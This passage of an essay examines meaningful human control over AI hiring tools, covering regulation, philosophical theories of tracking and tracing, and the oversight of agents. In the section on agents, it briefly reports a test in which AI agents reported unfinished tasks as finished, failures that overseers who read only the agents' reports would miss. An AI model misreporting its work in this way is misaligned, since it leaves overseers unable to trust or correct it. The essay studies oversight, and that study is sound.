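# Meaningful human control over AI, and the argument that AI cannot be separated from the people who shape its use

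## How AI enters decisions about jobs, loans and school places, and who takes part

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should shape what an automated system does and be able to answer for the result, which takes more than placing a human somewhere in the process. The phrase began in arguments about weapons, but researchers and regulators now apply the idea to more ordinary software that scores job applicants, estimates whether a borrower will repay or checks claims for public benefits. An organisation using such software can usually point to a person who takes the final decision. It is harder to establish how much that person really decides, and how much of the decision came from the engineers who built the software, the managers who chose its settings and the people whose old records went into it.

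### Which decisions, and what the software produces

Lawmakers have listed the decisions that matter most to a person's chances, and their lists overlap a good deal. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, a statute on automated decisions, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, buying or leasing property, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The European Union's AI Act has eight high-risk areas. According to *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, they include education, employment and essential services (such as public benefits), but housing has no area of its own. In all these decisions, an organisation holds something a person needs, and grants or refuses it based largely on a file about that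 person.

Software can enter these decisions at several points. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology), the Colorado statute covers outputs such as predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores. A score gives each applicant a number. A ranking puts applicants in order but doesn't show whether even the top one is suitable. A recommendation names a course of action, such as "interview" or "decline". Language models have also made written summaries easy to produce. A summary may contain no verdict, but a reader who sees only the summary cannot weigh what it leaves out.

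Software can reject a job application without any person acting. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how a typical application is handled. Software looks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. If the score falls below a set threshold, the employer may reject the application before any recruiter can look at it. The same page cites a survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more automation in hiring over the next five years.

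Employers also use much cruder filters, such as yes-or-no "kill questions" about whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. In the ICO's *Key findings* on employers' practice, the regulator does not count the result as a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the candidate. That seems correct for the right to work, but less convincing for a skill that the employer has chosen to require, since somebody judged the skill necessary before anyone applied.

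### How a CV becomes a number

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring system in five stages. Software first extracts structured facts, such as employers, dates and degrees, from the text of the CV and the job description. It then converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content, and compares the two vectors to produce a score. The applicants with the best scores form a shortlist, and a human resources professional then makes the final decision.

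A common way to do the comparison is cosine similarity. If **a** is the vector for the CV and **b** the vector for the job description, the similarity is

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

the product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It comes out at 1 when the vectors point the same way and at 0 when they are at right angles. A vendor could multiply by 100 and show the recruiter "82". That 82 would measure how closely a CV resembles an advertisement, which may have rather little to do with how well the person would do the job.

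Other tools produce similar-looking scores in different ways. Punzi and colleagues note that a large language model can also score applicants directly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes an imagined tool that transcribes recorded video interviews and rates each applicant from 0 to 100 per cent fit. Its developer has trained it on 1,000 earlier applicants and their answers. A score of 82 might therefore reflect overlap of wording, a language model's rating or resemblance to earlier applicants, and the person reading it cannot tell which from the number alone.

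*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, separates filtering, ranking and assessment. It treats assessment as a stronger claim than ranking, because it means saying how suitable a person is rather than only comparing them with someone else. According to the review, scoring applicants one at a time takes little computing power, but the scores are poorly calibrated between candidates, so a recruiter may learn nothing from a four-point gap. The review also reports an earlier comparison of the language model GPT-4 with recruiters on real CVs, which found limited agreement between them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the disagreement alone does not show which side was wrong, but it does suggest that a firm cannot replace one kind of judgment with the other and expect the same people to get through.

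### One recruiter, eight hours

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 job applications, uses a tool it has bought to score each one from 0 to 100, and gives one recruiter eight hours to choose ten people for interview. These numbers are invented but plausible, since the ICO describes an early-careers scheme with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. If the recruiter reads every application, she has about 29 seconds for each.

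| What the tool does | Files she reads | Time for each | Applicants nobody reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a score beside every file | 1,000 | 29 seconds | 0 |
| Ranks the files, and she stops after 200 | 200 | 2 min 24 s | 800 |
| Rejects everyone below 70, which leaves 200 | 200 | 2 min 24 s | 800 |
| Proposes ten people for interview | 10 | 48 minutes | 990 |

As the tool filters more, she can read each remaining file more carefully, but she has fewer people to choose from. In the last row, she could spend most of an hour on every file, but her only decision would be whether to object. The two middle rows have identical numbers and differ only in her access to the other files. With a ranking, she can scroll down to applicant 340 if she doubts the order. After automatic rejection, she can see that file only if the firm lets her bring it back.

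She cannot find mistakes about the 800 by reading the 200 carefully, but she could check a random sample of the rejected files. If the tool has wrongly screened out eight strong applicants and she spends one of her hours on 25 of those files, she has a little under a one in four chance of finding at least one of the eight. The firm would learn something about its tool by sampling across many hiring rounds, but she would find few of the strong applicants rejected in this round.

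The firm's staffing decision left 29 seconds to read each application, and the tool is one way to cope with that shortage of time. It would be unfair to compare the tool with a patient human who reads 1,000 applications properly, because the firm never offered applicants such a reader.

Researchers have standard terms for the recruiter's role. A *human in the loop* takes part in every decision. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting at the job site Jobindex, describes this as an integral role that influences each cycle of the system. A *human on the loop* watches the system run and can step in. A human who does neither is *out of the loop*. These labels fit individual decisions better than whole systems. Our recruiter, with a cut-off at 70, is in the loop for 200 applicants and out of it for 800, using the same tool. At Jobindex, by contrast, recruiters analyse the job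 advertisement, assess the tool's recommendations and add manual searches, so they can reach people the tool did not suggest.

Even when she is in the loop, she may rely on the score too much or too little. She may show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. For example, she may pass over a candidate because the screen shows a score of 41, even though the CV plainly describes the right experience. Or she may show *algorithm aversion*, discounting the machine's advice even when following it would give better results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* mentions an earlier study by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. This difference in trust would be aversion in the strict sense only if the AI's advice had been at least as good.

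European regulators worry more about the first tendency. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* warns that the process becomes in effect automated if operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. The paper uses a borrowed term, "quasi-automation", for human decisions made under this kind of influence, and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions treat that system as if it were deciding alone.

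### The people behind a score

An applicant who scores 64 at the firm with the cut-off of 70 is rejected without the recruiter ever seeing his name, but many people contributed to that rejection.

Some of the people who shape a hiring tool applied for jobs years ago. If the developer trained the tool on past hiring, those applicants' records and recruiters' decisions about them help determine what counts as a good candidate now, though few of the applicants will know it. Others may have been data labellers, who mark up examples for a model to learn from, perhaps by rating a recorded answer from one to five or tagging a line in a CV as management experience. Where the instructions were vague, the labellers' own interpretation became the standard.

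The developers come next, and often more than one company is involved. Punzi and colleagues, who wrote their paper with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, distinguish the upstream provider of a general-purpose language model from the downstream provider that uses it to build a hiring product. The downstream provider needs technical information that the upstream provider may keep secret. Any information the downstream provider lacks is also unavailable to the *deployer* (the firm that uses the tool), the *decision-maker* (here the recruiter) and the *decision subject* (the applicant).

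*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) sets out who controls what along this chain. Vendors design the algorithms but cannot see how they perform in each firm that uses them. Deployers choose the vendor and the configuration but cannot inspect the algorithm. Applicants can complain, contest a decision or opt out, but nobody can tell them the consequences in advance, and they have no access to the scoring method. The paper's table also has rows for regulators and auditors, but not for labellers, who tend to get little attention.

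The paper's most useful point is that a CV parser may show no bias when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once a firm combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and threshold. Suppose the parser fails to read dates in an unusual layout, the ranking algorithm marks down candidates with missing dates, and the few points they lose put them below the threshold. If that layout is common among applicants from one country, the firm has a discrimination problem that no single supplier would find in its own component.

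Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single actor could see enough to audit the assembled system, even if all the parties cooperated. This claim seems too strong, because cooperating companies could run test applications through the whole chain and compare the results. The researchers themselves recommend auditing the integrated system. Their evidence, a literature review and a reading of rules in the EU, New York City and Colorado, makes a good case that the obstacles exist but doesn't show how often they lead to unfair rejections.

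They call the underlying difficulty the "problem of many hands". It can produce a *responsibility gap*, in which a system causes harm and nobody seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. But the involvement of many people does not always leave a gap. If a manager picked 70 because it gave a convenient number of files, and knew that the vendor had never tested that cut-off, the manager can be asked to justify rejecting the applicant who scored 64. The parser is a harder case because each person did a defensible job and none had reason to expect the result.

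### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The UK government had promised parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. A 2011 doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence was less firm. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" from having it find a target and report it to a supervisor. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that a promise of human control means little until someone specifies what that control involves. A human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so in the loosest sense every weapon is already under human control.

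The paper set three minimum requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack must have adequate information, including why the system has suggested a particular target. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. Article 36 applied these requirements to *individual attacks*, arguing that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

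Governments accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" more quickly than a ban on autonomous weapons. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) gives some reasons: the phrase left room for weapons with some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and it let diplomats avoid defining autonomy. But this also left the phrase vague. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase was spreading without the words "over individual attacks", so people could take it to mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each strike.

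In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross was still urging states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Days later a UN conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, after opposition from the United States and Russia (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The delegates gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text.

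By then the phrase had long been used outside the military. Abbink and colleagues apply it to cars, medicine and decision-support systems, and give AI-based recruitment as a case where software could steer human decisions in harmful ways. Article 36's requirement of information applies easily to recruitment, since a recruiter needs to know why an applicant scored 64. The requirement of a positive action fits less well. A weapon does its harm when it fires, so requiring a person to act first can prevent that harm. In hiring, the harm is usually a rejection, which can happen without anyone acting, so requiring a person to approve every interview invitation would protect none of the 800.

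Philosophers have proposed that meaningful human control requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and its conduct to be traceable to a person who understands it (tracing). The test in data protection law is whether human involvement was meaningful. Either standard has to cover the applicant whose file nobody opened. Another question is whether the system can be separated from the people who shape its use. Software produced the score of 64, but a manager chose the cut-off that turned it into a rejection, and the firm had assigned one recruiter to 1,000 files that day.

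## What philosophers require of meaningful human control

Article 36 set requirements for weapons but offered no general theory of why meeting them amounts to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to supply one, with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Its two necessary conditions are *tracking* human reasons and *tracing* the system's conduct to a person who understands the system. Applied to hiring, these conditions imply that an automatic rejection can be under meaningful human control, while a rejection that a recruiter clicks herself can fall outside it.

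### Control over one's own actions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from *guidance control*, a 1998 theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is morally responsible for an action if the process in her that led to it meets two conditions. First, the process must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that across a wide enough range of situations, she would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Second, the process must be her own, which means that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may judge her for them.

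Both conditions match excuses that people already accept. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but be unable to, however good the reason. A brainwashed person may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who settles an important question by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew she was relying on chance.

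Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist can treat software as one more part of the process by which people act. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape causation, as some philosophers believe, handing any part of a decision to software might remove that responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the compatibilist approach and apply their conditions to the software together with the people and rules around it.

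### Tracking

A system tracks human reasons if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they illustrate with a tennis match. A viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, turns off the television and concludes that he is champion. But rain stopped play while she was making coffee, and the BBC was showing last year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and he wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not *know* that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

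To be under meaningful human control, a decision-making system must change its outputs both when the relevant facts change and when the moral reasons of the relevant people change. Good results are not enough, since a system can produce them by responding to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A hiring tool could make the same mistake if most of a firm's successful engineers happened to have used the same CV template.

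The firm with 1,000 applications could test its tool by changing one thing at a time. Adding two years of relevant experience to the file that scored 64 should raise the score, while rewording the same experience should leave it about the same. If the firm decides to stop counting gaps between jobs against applicants, some of them should move up the ranking. The software doesn't have to get every case right, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that work with probabilities and let the required reliability depend on the purpose.

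The cut-off of 70 does badly on this kind of test. Suppose the manager chose it because it left 200 files, about as many as one recruiter could read. If every applicant had been better qualified and scored ten points higher, the manager would have chosen 80. If the firm had assigned two recruiters, the manager would have chosen a lower number. So the cut-off depends on how much time recruiters have to read, and hardly at all on whether a given applicant could do the job. Saving time is a real human reason, and the cut-off tracks it, but the firm would probably not want to give that reason to the applicant who scored 64.

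What the recruiter thinks makes no difference to the 800 rejected applicants. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the rejections could still be under human control, because the reasons that count can belong to a designer, a manager or a legislator instead of the person at the screen. They took this position in a dispute about weapons. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro had argued that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Roorda thought that proper planning under NATO's targeting procedures could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubted that existing procedures would ensure it, because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough.

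A manager who set sensible criteria in advance and tested them could therefore control rejections that nobody reviewed one by one. A recruiter who clicks "reject" whenever the screen shows a low score adds very little control, even though she takes part in every decision.

### Reasons close to the action and far from it

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) sorts reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. A *proximal* reason is simple and usually close in time to the action, such as a driver's intention to steer right. A *distal* reason is more complex and more remote, such as her plan to get home safely. Values and social norms are more distal still. The scale is continuous, and different people tend to hold reasons at different points on it, with drivers near the proximal end and governments near the distal end.

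They used the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and the driver, who was supposed to be watching, did not brake. The car responded well to proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had braked in time. It responded badly to his more distal intention to arrive alive. A car designed around that intention could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane, since he had not touched the controls for a long time and had not reacted to several warnings.

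Hiring software can have the same defect. When a recruiter clicks "invite", the software sends the applicant an invitation, so it follows her proximal intentions perfectly. But she might approve all ten proposed candidates in four minutes without opening a file, while her more distal reason, and the firm's, is to interview people who could do the job. Software designed around that reason might hold the invitations until she had read the CVs. An override button gives her proximal control, which firms can easily mistake for all the control she needs.

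### Tracing

Tracing develops the other half of Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the requirement that the process be one's own. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving many people and a machine. They require that at least one person who helps design or use the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

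Users have a duty that begins before the system runs. A pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check and the aircraft then stops him from doing it, the responsibility traces back to that omission. If he did everything right and a designer's mistake stopped him, it may trace back to the designer. Designers also have to make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, the recruiter should find out before her eight hours begin whether she can open a rejected file. If she asks and the firm refuses, much of the responsibility for the 800 moves to whoever refused.

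### One condition without the other

Suppose the head of recruitment has tested the tool and found that it takes about ten points off anyone with a career break. The firm's policy is that career breaks should not matter, and she agrees. She knows that the cut-off will exclude some of these applicants, and she accepts that they may blame her. But the firm has signed a contract for the year, the vendor won't change the scoring, and the board insists on a cut-off of 70. The tracing condition is met, because one person understands both the tool and her own responsibility for its use. Tracking still fails, because the scores would be the same whatever the firm's policy on career breaks.

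Now suppose the tool works as the firm would wish. The vendor's tests show that scores rise with relevant experience however an applicant words it, and that the ranking changes when an employer drops a requirement. The engineers know the tool reads scanned CVs badly, but few applicants send them, and the engineers assume each employer checks for them. The recruiter expects to answer for the shortlist but believes the tool can read everything. The system tracks the firm's reasons in nearly every case, but tracing fails because neither the engineers nor the recruiter has both knowledge of the tool's limits and a sense of responsibility for its results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

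A critic could object that the tool with the career-break problem does track someone's reasons, namely the board's wish to save money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave room for this objection. They imagine a commander who seeks a military advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They judge that this attack meets both conditions, since the weapon responds to her reasons. The commander is plainly culpable, and they accept that people can use a system they control for bad ends. Whether the firm's tool fails tracking therefore depends on whether the relevant reason is the firm's stated policy or the board's wish to save money.

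### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that designers could work towards. The researchers, who came from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, developed the list by brainstorming and grouping their ideas. They did not test their proposal on working systems. One of their two examples is a hiring tool that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and annual reviews. Applicants who score above a threshold advance automatically, and neither they nor the employer get an explanation.

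The researchers want such a system to have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Engineers of self-driving cars already define the conditions in which a car can operate, such as road types and weather. The moral version also defines what the system ought and ought not to do. In hiring, the employer might want less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants might want a say in how they present themselves.

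People and software also need compatible *representations* of the task. "Teamwork" may mean one thing to an applicant, another to a manager, and a third in a model trained on annual reviews. Unless someone reconciles these meanings, the score cannot respond to the employer's reasons, because it measures a different quality from the one the employer has in mind.

The third property concerns ability and authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow a rule from research on human-machine systems, which can be written as

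responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to change, or have authority over more than they are able to handle. If the firm holds the recruiter with a cut-off at 70 responsible for all 1,000 outcomes, it breaks the first part of this rule, because she has authority over only 200. Removing the cut-off would give her authority over every file, but with 29 seconds for each, she would have more authority than she could handle. The head of recruitment who cannot change the scoring has accepted more responsibility than her authority covers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that a manager who merely signs off on an AI's recommendations may have final authority without the ability to use it.

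The last property is an explicit link between what the software does and what people decided. A forward link means anyone who makes a morally significant choice, such as setting a threshold, knows at the time that they are responsible for it. A backward link means someone investigating a bad outcome can readily find the choices that led to it, which requires the firm to record them. For the applicant who scored 64, the record would have to show who set the threshold at 70, when and why.

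Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but not sufficient even together. Each property comes in degrees, and they do not say how much is enough because they think the answer depends on the setting. Leaving this open is reasonable for designers trying to improve a system, but less useful to an applicant who wants to know whether a firm has fallen short.

### Whose reasons count

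Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system responds to be human and relevant, and they treat relevance as a moral question on which people may disagree. With a hiring tool, the employer wants ten good interviews by Friday, the applicant wants someone to read his file, and the law forbids certain kinds of discrimination regardless of what either wants. Two people could accept the definition and agree on every fact about the tool, but still disagree about which of these reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether the tool is under meaningful human control.

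The scale of reasons offers some help in settling conflicts between them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a rule under which no proximal reason may override a more distal one. Discrimination law would then prevail over the firm's plan for the week, which would prevail over the recruiter's wish to be done with a file. But the applicant has no obvious place on the scale, since he neither operates the system nor sets policy. His interest in a fair reading counts only if the law or the firm has already adopted it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues handle this better, because they include applicants' reasons when they set the system's limits, but they give no rule for settling conflicts.

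Reasons don't always settle a choice. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person deciding whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The same could be true of two applicants for the tenth interview, one with long experience and the other with unusual promise. If the recruiter sees scores of 82 and 81, she may not notice that she has a choice to make. Kozlovski argues that existing ways of making a system track reasons don't deal with such cases, and leaves the solution to later work.

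Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity in the word "reason". A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason but not a normative one. If the recruiter rejects people with career breaks because she wrongly believes they are unreliable, a tool that learned to copy her would track her motivating reasons very well.

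Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, since Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. An addict acts on her own desires but still lacks control, because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Kozlovski replies that ignoring what people want can also be wrong, as when a gambler tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it isn't clear that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp's reading seems better for hiring, where the recruiter is deciding someone else's chances.

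However, normative reasons raise their own problem. Classical utilitarians, among others, believe that a good moral reason for one person is a good reason for anyone. On that view, the benefit of hiring a particular applicant is a reason for the recruiter, the manager and the vendor's engineer alike. A tool that tracks this reason does not track any particular person's reason, so we cannot use tracking to determine who should answer when something goes wrong. Veluwenkamp argues that defenders of the account could reject such moral theories, or return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone. Veluwenkamp prefers a third option, which is to assign responsibility through tracing instead of tracking.

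In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reply that roles give reasons to particular people. A professor has a reason to make time for her own students that a stranger lacks. Even if a duty of confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, it binds her as a member of her university. So a system that tracks the reasons of her role tracks *her* reasons.

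This works well for a professor and her students, but less well in a firm where the duty not to discriminate falls on the company, the manager and the recruiter at once. Roles narrow the options there but don't single out one party. Baum and colleagues might not object, since they think several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. But tracking then can't do the sorting that Veluwenkamp asked about, and it seems simpler to let tracing do it.

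Some of the disagreement arises because people use the phrase "meaningful human control" for different purposes. Robbins (2023) discusses its many meanings, and Kozlovski cites Robbins among those who find it still vague and contested in law. Asaro wants a human decision close to each attack. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as whatever control makes a person morally responsible. Baum and colleagues put more weight on building systems whose risks are morally acceptable than on finding someone to blame. The firm with the career-break problem could satisfy Veluwenkamp's definition, since the head of recruitment or the board can answer for the choice, but still fall short of a standard of acceptable risk.

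### Is one informed person enough?

If we use tracing to decide who is accountable, it needs to be demanding, but its wording looks lax because it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the design or use of the system. A firm might try to satisfy it by pointing to an engineer at the vendor who knows the software thoroughly and accepts that people may blame her. This probably fails, because the person must be in a position to understand the effects of using the system, and the engineer is not if nobody has told her that the firm rejects everyone below 70. The manager who chose that cutoff is a better candidate, but only after testing what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people in the chain must be able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, which rules out a scapegoat who merely signs a form.

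The meaning of "understand" is less clear. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how a system usually behaves, or whether someone must know its inner logic, and notes that the account is deliberately vague about this. Kozlovski illustrates the problem with a case from earlier work. Herbert, an HR executive, turns down an applicant called April on a hiring system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but it is officially accredited and gives no reasons, so Herbert justifiably trusts it. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, cannot explain it, and has not shown himself to be a racist. If tracing holds at all, it must lead to someone else, perhaps at the vendor or the accrediting body.

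An explanation of each recommendation would have helped Herbert, but Kozlovski reports that Santoni de Sio regards explainable algorithms as neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. They can be insufficient because even if a vendor explained exactly how the tool arrived at 64, the applicant would still not know why the firm chose 70 as the cut-off.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that their version of tracing may be more demanding than the original. It requires moral understanding from everyone whose decisions about the system have moral implications, and a record that connects those decisions to outcomes. This suits hiring better, because the harm often comes from several choices combined. A log can show that the manager chose 70 on a certain day, but someone would still have to ask whether the manager understood what would follow.

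### Agents that act too often to check

AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, make both conditions harder to meet. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. It sorts them, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests. She would lose most of the agent's benefit if she approved every action, but if she only checked overall patterns from time to time, she might not discover a problem until it had done damage.

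Their answer is *anticipatory oversight*. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes a *normative agenda*, an explicit, revisable statement of the conditions on which she delegates the work. In the terms of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, she writes down her distal reasons. A human assistant would pick up many of these through training and conversation, but an agent may not. The agenda has four kinds of content, and the table gives an invented example of each for an agent that screens job applicants.

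| Content | What it settles | Example for a recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aim comes first in a conflict | Find ten people to interview; fairness comes before speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may do, and with which data and tools | It may reject applicants who lack a required licence; it may not search their social media |
| Considerations | Values, commitments and norms to weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Career breaks do not count against anyone |
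| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand over to a person | An unfamiliar qualification, or an unusual number of rejections from one country |

Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent had a good reason for every meeting it declined in a week, either that the slot was taken or that the topic was minor. But most of the refusals went to students who wanted supervision, because students tend to write at short notice. The group leader had never written down that mentoring matters to her, and she would notice the omission only by looking at the whole week. Inspection also reveals cases the agenda didn't cover and gives the people affected a chance to object.

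All this depends on technology that can follow reasons with exceptions, keep records that a person has time to read, and apply revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents can do this. They cite a live test in which researchers catalogued eleven ways that agents failed, including reporting unfinished tasks as finished. An overseer who inspected only the agent's own reports would have missed those failures. Baum and colleagues say that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and developers cannot yet support it, organisations should put off using them.

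They also hold the person in charge to *strict moral answerability*. She owes an explanation for any harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. Her explanation may clear her of blame by showing that her agenda was adequate, or that she could not reasonably have known what it lacked. This makes it less likely that harm will occur without anyone being obliged to explain it, but it does not give her any more power over what the agent does next.

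Baum and colleagues worry that their proposal could create an illusion of control. A written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a file of revisions all look like oversight, but an organisation could produce them as a ritual without changing what the agent does. They suggest ways to detect this, such as checking whether the agenda gives real reasons or only a list of rules, and whether anyone reads the records for patterns. They concede that none of these checks prevents the problem. A firm could also test for tracking directly, by changing the agenda and seeing whether the agent's decisions change.

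The proposal covers one person who oversees one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it does not yet cover oversight shared by several people or delegation by an institution. A firm that hires through a board, a manager and a recruiter falls outside it for both reasons, and would first have to decide which of them writes the agenda.

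## The argument that an AI system includes the people around it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking and tracing to software together with the people and rules around it. A vendor might define the system more narrowly, as only the scoring software. The firm's cut-off of 70 and its single recruiter would then be just the conditions in which the system runs, and the vendor could truthfully say that the system worked to specification. But if the system also includes the manager and the recruiter, the 800 unread rejections may count as a fault in it.

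The *inseparability argument* is that an AI system includes the people who design, deploy and inform it, because nobody can properly describe, judge or govern the system apart from them. Some versions are much stronger than others, and people can easily accept a modest version and then rely on a stronger one.

### From coal faces to computers

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research on British coal mining. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, studied the effects of mechanisation in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951). Under the older methods, a small group of men did the whole job of getting coal from a short stretch of the seam and divided the work among themselves. The longwall method used mechanical cutters and conveyors on a much longer face and split the work between shifts. A man shovelling coal onto the conveyor now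 depended on how well an earlier shift had prepared his stretch. Trist and Bamforth described miners who blamed the other shifts, put their own interests first and stayed away from work.

Chen and Metcalf (2024) trace the term to this study in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society. In their account, the researchers concluded that the mine could recover its efficiency only if they understood the machinery and the miners' social structures as a single unit. Trist's colleagues at the Tavistock Institute later compared coal faces with similar machinery but different working arrangements, and found that output was higher where teams divided the whole job among themselves. This is good evidence that machinery alone doesn't determine output. But to make the comparison, the researchers had to distinguish the machinery from the working arrangements,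 so calling the two inseparable cannot mean that no one can tell them apart.

Deborah Johnson extended the idea to morality in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argued that a computer system cannot be a moral agent because it has no intentions to act. But it isn't morally neutral, as a falling rock is, because people made it for a purpose. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute to the action, so a moral evaluation should cover all three. If a designer built a hiring tool to favour unbroken careers, that purpose shapes the recruiter's shortlist even if the recruiter doesn't know about that purpose.

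In *Ethical AI is Not about AI*, Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish two meanings of "AI". The narrow sense covers computational artefacts, such as algorithms, models and the machines that run them. The broad sense covers the whole system that these artefacts belong to, including social practices, norms and meanings. They call the neglect of the people involved "sociotechnical blindness", but they accept that others may keep using the narrow sense as long as nobody confuses the two. The claim that an AI system includes people is therefore partly a recommendation about how to use a word, and it has to be justified by its usefulness.

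Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, write that any sociotechnical system has technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning formal or informal social rules. AI adds artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings without having intentions, and technical rules that govern how these agents interact with each other and with other technologies. Recruiters' habit of ignoring low scorers would be an institution. Once the manager sets a cutoff score of 70 in the software, the habit becomes something closer to a technical rule, and it will continue even if every recruiter comes to disagree with it.

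### The argument in steps

None of these writers numbers their premises, but their texts support an argument like this:

1. AI software affects people only because other people build it, supply its data, put it to use and act on its output.
2. What happens as a result therefore depends on those people and their rules as well as on the software.
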